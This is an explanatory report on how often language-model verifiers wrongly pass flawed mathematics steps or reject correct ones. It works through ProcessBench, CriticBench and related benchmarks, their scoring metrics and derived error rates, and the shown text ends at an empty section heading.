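# How often language models pass wrong steps and reject right ones in mathematics verification benchmarks

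## What a step-by-step checker does and the two ways it can be wrong

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out their working before they give an answer. Comparing the final answer with an answer key catches some mistakes in the working, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a proof has no short answer to compare. Researchers therefore have a second model check the working. They use its judgments to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, or as a reward when they train a model to reason, so errors in those judgments can lead them to pick a worse attempt or reward bad reasoning.

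The verifier is the model that judges a solution, and the generator is the model that wrote it. One model can do both jobs. Some verifiers are critic models, general language models prompted to review a solution in words. Others are process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score each step for correctness. The modern PRM goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and trained a version of GPT-4 to predict, after each step, whether that step was correct. Labellers could also mark a step as neutral when it was not clearly right or wrong, for instance when it was technically valid but misleading.

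A step is usually a short paragraph of the solution, though where one step ends and the next begins is partly a matter of taste. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to redivide the solutions into steps before human experts labelled them, because some models had split their work into fragments and others had put several deductions in one paragraph. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead instructed the models to mark each step as they wrote.

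Suppose the problem is "If 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, what is x²?" The correct value is x = 11, so the answer is 121. Below is a flawed four-step solution, numbered from zero as in both benchmarks, with made-up output from a critic model and a PRM.

| Step | Working | Critic model's label | PRM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | correct | 0.98 |
| 1 | Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 6 = 5 | correct | 0.95 |
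| 2 | Move the 6 across: x = 5 − 6 = −1 | incorrect | 0.10 |
| 3 | Square the result: x² = (−1)² = 1 | incorrect | 0.60 |

The critic model also explains its judgment. It might write that step 2 should add 6 to both sides, which gives x = 11, and then end with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. In Hard2Verify, the verdict is a yes or no for each step or, if the researchers want only the first mistake, the number of that step, which would be 2 here. A verdict of −1 means the critic model found no mistake.

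The PRM outputs only the column of numbers, so someone has to choose a cut-off, the score below which a step counts as wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, this PRM rejects step 2 and passes the rest. At 0.7 it also rejects step 3, and at 0.97 it also rejects step 1, which is correct. A higher cut-off catches more mistakes but also rejects more correct steps. For the PRMs in their test that produced such scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on their grade-school problems and used it for the harder ones too.

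A PRM can also give one score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct. In the example, the product is about 0.06.

Math-Shepherd, an early open PRM, was trained on labels based on estimates of how often a step leads to the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that generators often reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on hard problems, so these labels can mark a wrong step as correct.

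### Two errors and their confusing names

Whether the item under judgment is a single step or a whole solution, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is sound** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Item is flawed** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

A false acceptance occurs when the verifier passes a flawed item, as the PRM would if it gave step 2 a high score. A false rejection occurs when it flags a sound item, as the PRM does with step 1 when the cut-off is 0.97. The false acceptance rate is measured over flawed items and the false rejection rate over sound ones, so a false acceptance rate of 20% means that the verifier passed a fifth of the flawed items. The share of passed items that are flawed is a different quantity, which also depends on how many of the items were flawed.

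*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms and gives examples of both errors from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one case, the model accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. In another, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area on the grounds that the diagram did not make clear which side was which. Zhou and colleagues found that when the model missed an error, it tended to repeat the faulty working instead of recalculating, and when it rejected sound work, it tended to treat a point of style as a mistake.

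Most papers call these errors false positives and false negatives, but the meaning of these terms depends on what counts as "positive". Pandit and colleagues make "correct" the positive class, so a false positive is a flawed step that the verifier passed. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) reverses the terms, so accepting an invalid proof is a false negative and rejecting a valid one is a false positive.

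Anyone who mixes up the two conventions will read results backwards. Sun tested a checking system on 21 proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and reported three false positives and no false negatives, meaning that the system rejected three valid proofs and accepted no invalid ones. Under the Hard2Verify convention, the same counts would mean that it accepted three invalid proofs and rejected no valid ones.

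Papers that use the same dataset can still define "positive" differently. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports whole-proof results on Hard2Verify with the positive class reversed, so that a positive is a proof with at least one incorrect step. In a third usage, a false positive is a solution that reaches the right final answer by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues use the phrase this way, and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) is about false positives in this sense. They occur because grading against an answer key checks only the final answer.

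"False acceptance" and "false rejection" are safer terms because they describe what the verifier did, so the rest of this report uses them regardless of the original paper's wording.

### Three checking tasks

Benchmarks differ in how much they require of a verifier. The least demanding task is to judge whether the whole solution is sound. In the first-error task, used in ProcessBench, the verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The most detailed task, used in *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), is to label every step. Hard2Verify includes all three tasks and counts a solution as sound only if every step is sound.

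The same set of verdicts can be right or wrong depending on the task. Suppose a verifier reads the example above, rejects step 1 and accepts every other step. If the task is to judge the whole solution, the verifier is right that the solution is flawed, but for a bad reason, much as a generator can get an answer right for a bad reason. If the task is to find the first error, the verifier is wrong, because the mistake is in step 2. If the task is to label every step, it has falsely rejected step 1 and falsely accepted step 2, and perhaps step 3 too.

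Mislocation is rejecting a flawed solution but pointing to the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues list it separately, as "inaccurate step identification", but the standard score for first-error tasks counts it together with false acceptance. Suppose a verifier reads 100 flawed solutions. It correctly locates the first error in 60, points to the wrong step in 25 and finds no error in 15. Its published score on flawed solutions will be 60%. The remaining 40% is easy to mistake for the false acceptance rate, but that rate is only 15%, and the other 25 points are mislocation.

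Even a careful verifier can flag the wrong step, because an error may not show until later. A solution to a word problem might begin with a plausible but wrong equation and look fine until the last step gives a negative number of apples. A verifier that checks the steps in order may object only there. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, analyse this gap between where an error arises and where it shows. They separate two tests of a step: whether it follows from what came before, and whether it can support what comes next. A step can pass the first and fail the second. They prove that no rule relying on the first test alone can find, in every solution, the earliest point at which either test fails. Even that point may come after the step that caused the error, so their method looks for evidence in the steps that follow and then works back to a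 likely source.

### Why later steps are hard to label

Step 3 of the example correctly squares −1 to get 1, but the −1 is wrong. Should a verifier pass the step?

Zheng and colleagues treat the question as debatable and avoid it by asking only for the earliest error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a "fundamental ambiguity" between a step's local correctness and its contribution to the final answer, and its dataset excludes everything after the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake when they trained their PRM, but they did so to keep labelling costs down and to simplify the comparison with models trained on final results alone.

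Pandit and colleagues grade strictly, as examiners do in proof competitions, and count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error. Their instructions to annotators give the example of a step that says 1 + 1 = 3, followed by one that adds 5 to get 8. Both are incorrect, even though 3 + 5 is 8. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) puts steps like the second in a separate category. It calls a step with a mistake of its own a "native error", and a step that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise an "accumulation error". To tell them apart, the paper uses a language model to identify which earlier steps each step depends on. A later step that does not depend on the faulty one can still be correct.

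So step 3 goes unjudged in ProcessBench, counts as wrong in Hard2Verify, and is an accumulation error for Mukherjee and colleagues. These labelling choices affect the published rates. The imaginary PRM, with its cut-off at 0.5, identifies the first error correctly, but under Hard2Verify's strict rule its passing of step 3 is a false acceptance. Pandit and colleagues include the rule in the critic model's prompt, whereas a PRM relies only on how it was trained to judge steps. Some of a PRM's false acceptances under strict labelling may therefore occur because it judges each step on its own merits, not because it missed the original mistake.

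### Turning verdicts into scores

Nearly all the published scores are based on two rates. With "sound" as the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound items that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed items that it rejects.

TPR = sound items accepted ÷ all sound items

TNR = flawed items rejected ÷ all flawed items

The false rejection rate is 100% minus the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct work the checker accepts. The false acceptance rate is 100% minus the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of incorrect work it rejects. The exception is tasks that ask for the first error, where 100% minus TNR also includes cases in which the checker reports an error but picks the wrong step. Researchers combine TPR and TNR using either a plain average or a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the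 two.

Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2

Balanced F1 = (2 × TPR × TNR) ÷ (TPR + TNR)

Zheng and colleagues call the second of these F1, but that name usually means the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the same as TPR. Precision is the share of accepted items that are sound, and it varies with the make-up of the test set. Balanced F1 replaces precision with TNR. Pandit and colleagues added the word "balanced" to prevent confusion.

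Plain and balanced scores differ greatly when most steps are sound. In PRMBench, an average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so the base rate (the share of steps that are flawed) is about 16%. At that rate, a verifier that accepts all of 1,000 steps is right about the 840 sound ones and wrong about the 160 flawed ones, which gives it a plain accuracy of 84%. Its ordinary F1 is even higher, at 91%, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 84%. But its TPR is 100% and its TNR is zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its balanced F1 is zero.

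A useful verifier may be only slightly more accurate than one that accepts every step. A verifier that accepts 95% of the sound steps and catches half of the flawed ones is right 87.8% of the time, which is less than four percentage points better. Its balanced F1 is 65.5%.

Balanced F1 also doesn't depend on which class is positive, because swapping the classes only swaps TPR and TNR, and the formula is symmetric in the two. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes the Hard2Verify score as the harmonic mean of "error-recall and specificity", which treats an error as the positive case but gives the same number. Ordinary F1 does depend on the choice. For the verifier that accepts everything, it falls from 91% to zero when "flawed" is the positive class.

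Measures also differ in the score they give a verifier that always returns the same verdict. Balanced accuracy gives it 50%, and some researchers rescale so that it gets 0. *VerifierBench* (2026), which concerns checking programs for AI agents and not mathematics, does this by using TPR + TNR − 100.

Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing in all of their tasks. That is fair for a yes-or-no label on a step, but too high for the first-error task, where a guesser must also pick the right step. On ten-step solutions, a verifier that tossed a coin to decide whether there was an error, and then picked a step at random, would locate only 5% of the errors and have a balanced F1 of about 9. A score of 30 in that task is poor, but well above guessing.

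No single score shows whether a verifier is more likely to pass wrong steps or reject correct ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct steps and catches 50% of wrong ones has a balanced F1 of 64, and so does one that accepts 50% of correct steps and catches 90% of wrong ones. When checking proofs, the first would pass half of the wrong steps, while the second would reject half of the correct ones.

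## Judging a whole solution right or wrong: CriticBench

Between October 2023 and February 2024, three research groups each released a benchmark called CriticBench. In two of them, a language model judges whether a complete answer is right or wrong, the least demanding of the checking tasks. The models tested on these two date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are out of date. The third, *CriticBench* (2024), later renamed CriticEval, tests among other things how closely a model's quality ratings match human ones, so it gives neither a false acceptance rate nor a false rejection rate.

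Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built CriticBench, the earliest of the three benchmarks, from 3,234 answers, half of them flawed. Google's PaLM-2 models wrote the answers. Of these, 1,136 are solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and the rest concern programming and general knowledge. The researchers wanted flawed answers that would be hard to spot, so for the word problems they chose the wrong result that the model reached most often. In one example, the model calculates the price of a razor when two packs are on a buy-one-get-one-free offer, but charges for both packs.

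Luo and colleagues scored verifiers by plain accuracy. Half of the answers were flawed, so this equals balanced accuracy, and random guessing scores 50%. On the GSM8K part, models of medium size or smaller scored about 50%, and the largest PaLM-2 was the only pretrained model that did clearly better. A score near 50% does not determine either error rate, since a verifier that always gives the same verdict also scores 50%. In the rare cases where a model gave no readable verdict, the researchers recorded its verdict as "correct", which slightly biases the results towards acceptance.

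### The larger CriticBench

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) draws on 15 datasets and tests 17 models. Its 3,825 responses, written by eight models from the GPT, LLaMa-2 and Vicuna families, cover five types of task: mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, coding and simple algorithms such as counting objects. Mathematics is the largest group, with 1,304 responses. Its problems come from GSM8K, the harder competition set MATH, and two other collections, AQuA and TabMWP.

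Each response has one label, correct or wrong, and no labels on its steps. To assign it, Lin and colleagues first had a program compare the final answer with the answer key. GPT-4 then reviewed the response, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. The review caught some responses with right answers but wrong reasoning. One problem asks how long two machines take to make ten yo-yos if one makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9. The generator calculated 120 minutes and then wrote "C) 120". Option C was 36 minutes, the right answer, so the program marked the response correct. GPT-4 and the human reviewer marked it wrong.

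GPT-4 therefore helped label the data it was later tested on. If both the program and GPT-4 missed a flaw, the response could stay in the benchmark as "correct", and GPT-4 would get credit for accepting it again. This may make its scores somewhat too high.

### A score that favours rejection

Lin and colleagues report ordinary F1 with "wrong" as the positive class. Recall is then the TNR, and precision is the share of rejected responses that are flawed. Neither gives the false rejection rate, because precision falls both when a model rejects more correct responses and when a smaller share of all responses is flawed.

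In CriticBench, 51.63% of the responses are wrong. A verifier that tosses a coin therefore has a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 50.80, the figure Lin and colleagues publish for random guessing. They give no F1 for a verifier that rejects every response, but it follows from a recall of 100% and a precision of 51.63%.

F1 = (2 × 51.63 × 100) ÷ (51.63 + 100) = 68.1

So a verifier can beat the published baseline by 17 points without reading anything. Its false rejection rate would be 100%.

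The researchers tried three prompts. One called for only a verdict, one called for an analysis followed by a verdict, and one included worked examples of critiques. The table shows F1 for selected models, along with the score for rejecting every solution. The mathematics column gives results for the prompt with examples.

| Verifier | Verdict only | Analysis, then verdict | With examples | Mathematics |
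|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 | 92.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 | 62.01 |
| LLaMa-2-70b chat | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 | 66.85 |
| Mixtral-8×7b | not tested | not tested | 63.98 | 72.43 |
| Vicuna-13b | 40.99 | 11.84 | 46.05 | 44.39 |
| Coin toss | 50.80 | 50.80 | 50.80 | 57.08 |
| Reject everything (derived) | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 79.9 |

The best scores of GPT-4 and LLaMa-2-70b chat, 86.04 and 67.64, come from different prompts. With the same prompt, the gap between them is 14 points when the models give only a verdict and 26 points when they see examples. Lin and colleagues list LLaMa-2-70b chat's 67.64 as almost 17 points better than random guessing, but it is slightly below the 68.1 that a model would score by rejecting every solution. Of the 17 models, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 score above 68.1 with any prompt, and GPT-3.5 does so with only one prompt.

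An F1 of 67.64 is compatible with almost any false rejection rate. LLaMa-2-70b chat could get this score by accepting every sound response and 49% of the flawed ones, or by rejecting every sound response and accepting only 1% of the flawed ones. GPT-4's F1 of 86.04 limits the rates more tightly, to at most 24.5% for false acceptance and at most about 35% for false rejection. GPT-4 could reach either limit only if the other rate were zero. These ranges, like the other derived rates below, assume that Lin and colleagues calculated F1 over all the responses together, as they evidently did for the coin toss.

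F1 on the flawed class makes more sense when flaws are rare. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) uses it because 86.86% of the answers in its dataset are correct, so a score based on the correct class would reward a verifier for accepting everything. With only 13.14% of answers flawed, a verifier that rejects every answer gets an F1 of only about 23. In CriticBench, most responses are flawed, so the same score rewards a verifier for rejecting responses. Balanced F1 avoids both problems, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) adopts it for that reason.

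### Two prompts, two sets of error rates

Lin and colleagues also report how often one model, Vicuna-13b, rejected responses. This open model with 13 billion parameters rejected 22.04% of responses when it gave only a verdict and 4.8% when it had to write an analysis first. But 51.63% of the responses were flawed. Even if every rejection was right, the model caught only 22.04 ÷ 51.63, or about 43%, of the flawed responses with the verdict-only prompt, and 4.8 ÷ 51.63, or about 9%, with the analysis prompt. Its false acceptance rates were therefore at least about 57% and 91%.

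The rejection rates and F1 scores together give estimates of both errors. F1 equals twice the number of flawed responses correctly rejected, divided by the sum of all rejections and all flawed responses. With the verdict-only prompt, Vicuna-13b therefore correctly rejected 0.4099 × (22.04 + 51.63) ÷ 2, or 15.1%, of the whole set, which is 29% of the flawed responses. Its other rejections, 6.9% of the set, were of sound responses, so it wrongly rejected 14% of the sound responses.

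| Vicuna-13b | Verdict only | Analysis, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rejected (published) | 22.04% | 4.8% |
| F1 (published) | 40.99 | 11.84 |
| Lowest possible false acceptance rate (derived) | 57% | 91% |
| Estimated false acceptance rate (derived) | 71% | 94% |
| Estimated false rejection rate (derived) | 14% | 3% |

The derived rates do not appear in the paper. They cover all five types of task, so the rates for mathematics alone could be quite different. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model was inconsistent because it had too little training in critique.

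Vicuna-13b's F1 score of 40.99 is almost ten points below the 50.80 for a coin toss because it rejected so few responses. Its verdicts were still better than chance. By the same estimate, about 69% of the responses it rejected were flawed, compared with about 52% if a coin toss had chosen them, and its balanced accuracy was about 57%. A CriticBench score below 50.80 can therefore come from a lenient verifier that has some ability to tell sound work from flawed work.

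### Model size

This matters for the paper's best-known claim about size, that models show some ability to critique, meaning a higher F1 than the coin toss, only above 13 billion parameters. The results with worked examples fit the claim fairly well. Of the eight general models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, only Mistral-7b scored higher than the coin toss, with an F1 of 55.70. All seven larger models did (counting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose sizes are undisclosed), though Vicuna-33b and the base version of LLaMa-2-70b were less than two points above it.

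With the verdict-only prompt, the pattern disappears. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMa-2 scored 60.47, while Vicuna-33b scored 23.96 and the instruction-trained Mixtral scored 33.36. Model size can hardly explain that order. Differences in how often the models reject responses could explain much of it, but Lin and colleagues give no rejection rates for these models.

Training models to write critiques also moves the threshold. Auto-J and UltraCM, two 13-billion-parameter models trained this way, scored 65.29 and 61.11. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on critiques pooled from several other models scored 75.66 on the same benchmark, compared with 78.75 for GPT-4 and an average of 55.58 for other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Unlike Auto-J and UltraCM, the 7-billion-parameter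 model also beats the policy of rejecting everything. The 13-billion figure therefore describes, at most, general models of 2023 with one kind of prompt.

### Mathematics

Generators did worse on mathematics than on the benchmark as a whole, and 66.49% of their mathematical responses are flawed. The higher base rate raises the score for a coin toss to 57.08 and the score for rejecting everything to 79.9. Only four of the 15 general models beat the coin: GPT-4, Mixtral-8×7b, LLaMa-2-70b chat and GPT-3.5. Only GPT-4 beat the policy of rejecting everything. (The paper's appendix gives the name "LLaMa-2-70b chat" to three rows, but their order shows that 66.85 belongs to the real one.)

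GPT-4's score of 92.55 means that its false acceptance rate on mathematics is at most 14% and its false rejection rate is at most 32%. As before, it could reach either limit only if it made no errors of the other kind. The limit on false rejection is looser because only a third of the responses are sound, so rejecting many of them takes few points off the score.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that models are better at critiquing mathematics than at doing it. LLaMa-2-70b chat, for example, solved 36.89% of the problems and scored 66.85 as a critic. But the first number is an accuracy, and the second is an F1 score on a set where two thirds of the responses are flawed. A verifier that rejected every response would score about 80 on that set, even if it couldn't solve any of the problems.

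### Right verdicts with poor reasons

No one appears to have published a full rerun of either benchmark with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a small check in *RealCritic* by Tang, Li and colleagues (2025). They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from September 2024, critique solutions to 100 MATH problems from the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. Graduate students in science and engineering then read the critiques. If the model had rightly rejected a solution, the students checked whether it had found the real error. If it had rightly accepted one, they checked whether its critique still described some step as wrong.

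The model's verdict was right 81.3% of the time, but nearly a third of those right verdicts (26.0% of all critiques) came with a poor analysis. Tang and colleagues do not say how many of these critiques rejected a solution but missed its real error, which is the equivalent of mislocation when there are no step labels. Lin and colleagues score only the verdict, so such a critique gets full credit in their benchmark. Tang and colleagues address the problem by having the model correct the work it has criticised and then checking the new answer.

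## Finding the first wrong step: ProcessBench

ProcessBench uses the first-error task, in which a verifier names the earliest wrong step or returns −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, released it in 2024, and researchers were still reporting scores on it in 2026.

### Building the benchmark

The 3,400 solutions answer problems from four public test sets. GSM8K accounts for 400 of the solutions, and the harder sets MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH account for 1,000 each. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, but a bug in the code kept two of them, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, out of the MATH subset.

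One MATH problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The generator, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, correctly reduces 568° to 208° in step 1. In step 2 it uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign. It then gets n = 28, but the right answer is 152. The label for this solution is 2, so a verifier that answers 3, 4 or −1 is marked wrong.

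Zheng and colleagues chose the solutions so that half had the right final answer. Human experts then checked the working for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts, and missing justifications that affect whether the solution holds. They found mistakes in 94 of the 500 MATH solutions with right answers. Together with the 500 that had wrong answers, that makes 594 flawed solutions in the MATH subset and leaves 406 sound ones.

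The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a proficiency exam. Even so, they were unsure how to solve some competition problems, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined and then a fifth, until three had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers dropped the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, roughly 1,450, and kept 3,400.

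### Where the experts disagreed

Discarding these solutions probably makes the published accuracies too high, since a solution that five experts disagree on is likely to be hard for a verifier too. The effect should be larger for flawed solutions. Among the MATH solutions that were kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 91.9% of the sound ones but only 59.4% of the flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards may bias the mix of problems, but add that some of the discarded solutions may have been too hard for the annotators.

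Experts can also agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where it goes wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators mark 18 model-written solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Agreement rose to 64.3% when choices one step apart counted as a match. Annotators may likewise have agreed that some of the solutions dropped from ProcessBench were wrong, but disagreed about where. Those solutions could not be used to test whether a verifier can locate an error, but they could have shown whether it accepts flawed work.

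Zheng and colleagues also warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong. A verifier that finds the real first error is marked wrong if the label points to a different step, and its answer counts as a false rejection if the annotators found no error. The researchers could check for missed errors only when the final answer was wrong, because a wrong answer shows that the solution contains an error. They removed the solutions with wrong answers in which the annotators had found no error, which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

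Judging by the agreement figures, an average annotator agreed with the final label on about 87% of the flawed MATH solutions and 97% of the sound ones. Both percentages are inflated, because each annotator's vote helped decide the label and the worst disagreements had already been removed. A verifier that scores 85% on flawed MATH solutions is therefore about as close to the labels as a single expert, and it is hard to say what a higher score would mean.

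### An upper bound on false acceptance

Zheng and colleagues report each verifier's accuracy on correct solutions, its accuracy on flawed ones, and the F1 score that combines the two. Subtracting the first accuracy from 100% gives the false rejection rate. Subtracting the second gives only an upper bound on the false acceptance rate, which can be much lower, because the remainder also includes flawed solutions where the verifier reported an error but at the wrong step.

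A model's false acceptance rate can be much lower than its failure rate on flawed solutions. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, accepted only 12 of the 193 sound solutions (6.2%) and located the first error in 92 of the 207 flawed ones (44.4%). If its 115 failures on flawed solutions (55.6%) were all false acceptances, it would have accepted flawed solutions about nine times as often as sound ones. It far more likely rejected nearly everything and often pointed to the wrong step. If it accepted flawed solutions no more often than sound ones, at most 12 of the 115 failures were false acceptances, and in at least 103 it rejected the solution but pointed to the wrong step.

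Under the same assumption, any verifier's false acceptance rate is no higher than its accuracy on sound solutions. This second upper bound is useful only for very strict verifiers. If a verifier accepts 95% of sound solutions, the bound shows only that its false acceptance rate is at most 95%.

Two verifiers can have similar scores on flawed solutions but very different scores on sound ones. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B located 41.9% of first errors and Llama-3.3-70B located 43.3%, but the 8B model accepted 2.7% of the sound solutions and the 70B model accepted 94.6%.

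A verifier that places the first error too early in a flawed solution has rejected a correct step, so overly strict verifiers lose points on flawed solutions as well as correct ones. A verifier that places it too late has rightly rejected the solution but accepted a wrong step, which matters to anyone who uses its judgments to reward individual steps.

Models often pick the wrong step even when they don't have to decide whether a solution contains an error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave two critic models 200 flawed MATH solutions from ProcessBench and asked only for the number of the first wrong step in each. Qwen2.5-7B was right 38.0% of the time and Mistral-Small-24B 33.0%. Guessing from position alone would have been right 18.9% of the time.

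*VeryTrace* (2026) directly reports a false acceptance rate of 9.7% and a false rejection rate of 11.4% on the GSM8K subset, for a verifier that checks the structure and constraints of each step. Llama-3.3-70B locates 72.5% of first errors on the same subset, but the remaining 27.5% is not comparable with the 9.7%. It includes solutions where Llama flagged the wrong step, so Llama's false acceptance rate could be lower than 9.7%.

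### The original results on MATH

The table shows the results Zheng and colleagues published for six verifiers on the MATH subset. The first two are PRMs and the others are critic models. The two error-rate columns are derived by subtraction.

| Verifier | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | False rejection | False acceptance, at most | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 18.0% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 82.0% | 29.5 |
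| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 48.0% | 90.1% | 9.9% | 52.0% | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 53.7% | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4% | 76.6% | 23.4% | 45.6% | 63.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 21.9% | 78.7 |
| o1-mini | 83.5% | 95.1% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 88.9 |

Three of the verifiers have a balanced F1 between 61 and 64, but their false rejection rates differ widely. GPT-4o rejected nearly a quarter of the sound solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B rejected about one in 14. GPT-4o also located more of the errors, so the two have similar balanced F1 scores.

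QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini were early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. QwQ rejected sound solutions about as often as GPT-4o did but located far more errors, so extra strictness can't explain its lead over GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-mini did best at both accepting sound solutions and locating errors. But the comparison favours QwQ, because its verdicts, like those of Qwen2.5-72B, are majority votes over eight attempts, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini had one attempt each. In a single run, QwQ's balanced F1 was 56.3, below GPT-4o's. It located 58.6% of first errors and accepted only 54.2% of sound solutions.

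With 594 flawed and 406 sound solutions, chance can shift most of these accuracies by two to four percentage points in either direction. The gaps between Qwen2.5-72B and the PRM trained on PRM800K, the set of human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, could therefore be due to chance.

All of these rates are per solution, and a verifier gets credit for a sound solution only if it passes every step. Sound MATH solutions have six steps on average. If false rejections were independent, a verifier that wrongly rejected 1.7% of sound steps would reject about 10% of six-step sound solutions, which is the PRM800K model's rate. A false rejection rate from ProcessBench will therefore look high compared with one measured on single steps.

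### Why estimated labels did worse than human ones

The two PRMs in the table differ in both their training labels and the language models they were built from. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed the second difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four sets of labels. These are their results on the MATH subset.

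| Source of the labels | Training samples | First error located | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 18.9% | 96.6% |
| Estimates (new data) | 860,000 | 35.2% | 71.9% |
| Verdicts of a language model (same new data) | 860,000 | 33.5% | 94.8% |
| Human experts (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 48.0% | 90.1% |

The PRM trained on human labels performed best, although its dataset was the smallest. Training a newer base model on Math-Shepherd's data cut false rejections to 3.4%, from 18.0% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM, but barely changed the share of errors located. This suggests that the labels limited the model's ability to locate errors.

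To estimate a step's label, the researchers cut the solution off after that step and had a language model finish it eight times. If any of the eight attempts reached the right final answer, they labelled the step correct. The method therefore measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, which it may do even when the step is wrong. A model continuing from the step x = 5 − 6 = −1 in the earlier worked example might go back to x = 11 and reach the right answer of 121, and the wrong step would be labelled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this overestimation, caused by models that reflect on earlier work, and notes that the labels also depend heavily on which model finishes the solution.

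If each attempt has a probability p of reaching the right answer, the chance that a step is labelled correct is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

With p at 10%, this comes to 57%, so a wrong step from which the model recovers one time in ten will usually be labelled correct. A valid step in a problem so hard that the model succeeds one time in ten will be labelled wrong 43% of the time. Requiring more of the eight attempts to succeed would catch more wrong steps but also mislabel more valid ones. When Zhang and colleagues raised the requirement, their PRMs got worse.

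The second and third rows of the table show the damage most clearly, because those two PRMs were trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. They located about the same number of errors, but the PRM trained on estimates rejected 28.1% of sound solutions, while the one trained on a language model's verdicts rejected 5.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the 94 flawed MATH solutions with right final answers separately. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the first error in 9.6% of them, compared with about 21% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers (derived from the published figures). The PRM trained on human labels located it in 50.0% and about 48%, respectively. Training on estimates seems to have made the first model rely on the final answer, which is little help in finding errors when that answer is right.

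Familiarity with MATH problems may explain part of the human labels' advantage on this subset, since PRM800K consists entirely of them, though the researchers removed those that appear in ProcessBench. But the PRM trained on PRM800K also had the highest balanced F1 of the four on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

Automatic labels can nevertheless work well after filtering. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the estimates and a language model's verdicts agreed on where the first error was. In their test, this left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. They also used this filter on the training data for two PRMs they planned to release, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 72-billion-parameter version. Both scored higher on MATH than the PRM trained on human labels.

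### Scores from 2025 and 2026

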